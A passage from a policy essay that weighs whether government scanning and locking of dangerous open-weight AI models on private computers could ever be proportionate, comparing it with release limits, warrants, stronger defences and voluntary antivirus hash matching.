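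Searches under warrant burden the fewest people, and they let detectives examine the prompts, pictures and messages that show what a suspect did with the model. But police have to suspect someone first, and they may have no warning about a person who works alone.

**Stronger defences** work even if the attacker used a closed model or one that nobody has banned. NTIA suggested better filters for fraudulent e-mails, restrictions on physical materials and systems that are harder to damage. Epoch's Firefox experiment suggests another step, delivering security fixes to users before attackers can study them. Open models can help defenders too, as they helped Hugging Face in July. But in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this benefit overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics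 in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good reason to delay the release of dangerous models, but a weak one for deleting copies already on disks, since the gang would be among the last to lose theirs.

No one who has made detailed recommendations asks for access to private machines. NTIA's options are limits on release, duties on platforms and defences against particular harms. Casper and colleagues list safeguards ranging from filtering training data to tracing how models spread, but the tracing is meant to help study models and enforce licences, not to delete them. Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open models. Another Lawfare article favours scrutinising each component over either banning open models or leaving them alone. Vagle (2026) proposes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include free-speech protections, whether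 or not weights count as speech.

Their silence about scanning is weak evidence against it, because most of them were not asked about it. But it does show that people who take the risks seriously see many other measures to try first.

### When could scanning be proportionate?

Courts that apply a proportionality test generally ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it would help, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a legitimate aim. A scan-and-delete scheme might pass the rest of the test if all of these were true:

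- The model gives untrained people substantial help with mass killing or something comparably serious, beyond what they could get from books, search engines or permitted models.
- It runs on ordinary computers, so checks by cloud companies would miss it.
- People have already downloaded it, and removing it from hosting sites has not contained it.
- Most copies are still exact, so the scanner can use hashes and make almost no mistakes.
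- The scanner locks the file instead of destroying it, sends no report, looks for nothing else and stops on a fixed date.

An accidental release might meet these conditions. Suppose a company publishes a 20 GB model by mistake, and government scientists find that it gives reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus. If 50,000 people have downloaded it by the second day, few will have altered it. Locking most of those copies at once, before people repackaged the model, could stop it from spreading. The same scan a year later would find far fewer copies.

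A compulsory scanner might not be necessary. The government could ask antivirus companies to add the hashes of banned models to their detection lists and let owners override a match. Most casual owners would probably leave the file locked. A compulsory scanner would mainly affect the people who would have overridden the match, and many of them could evade it too. To justify compulsion, the government would need evidence that enough dangerous people would override a match but fail to evade a compulsory scanner.

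NTIA proposed restricting access to models only when the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit. In 2024 it did not think the evidence justified even restricting their release. The evidence on hacking has become much stronger since then, but it mostly concerns models that run on servers. Scanning should have to meet a higher standard than a limit on release, because it burdens every computer owner, not only developers.

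Whether deletion would reduce the danger enough depends mostly on how much a local model adds to what a dangerous person could already do, and on how soon a permitted model would match the banned one. Researchers could measure the first by giving some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then comparing how they did on harmless versions of dangerous tasks. If developers published an equally capable model four months later, deletion would delay the danger by four months. That could be enough time to repair a software flaw, but probably not to prepare for a new virus.
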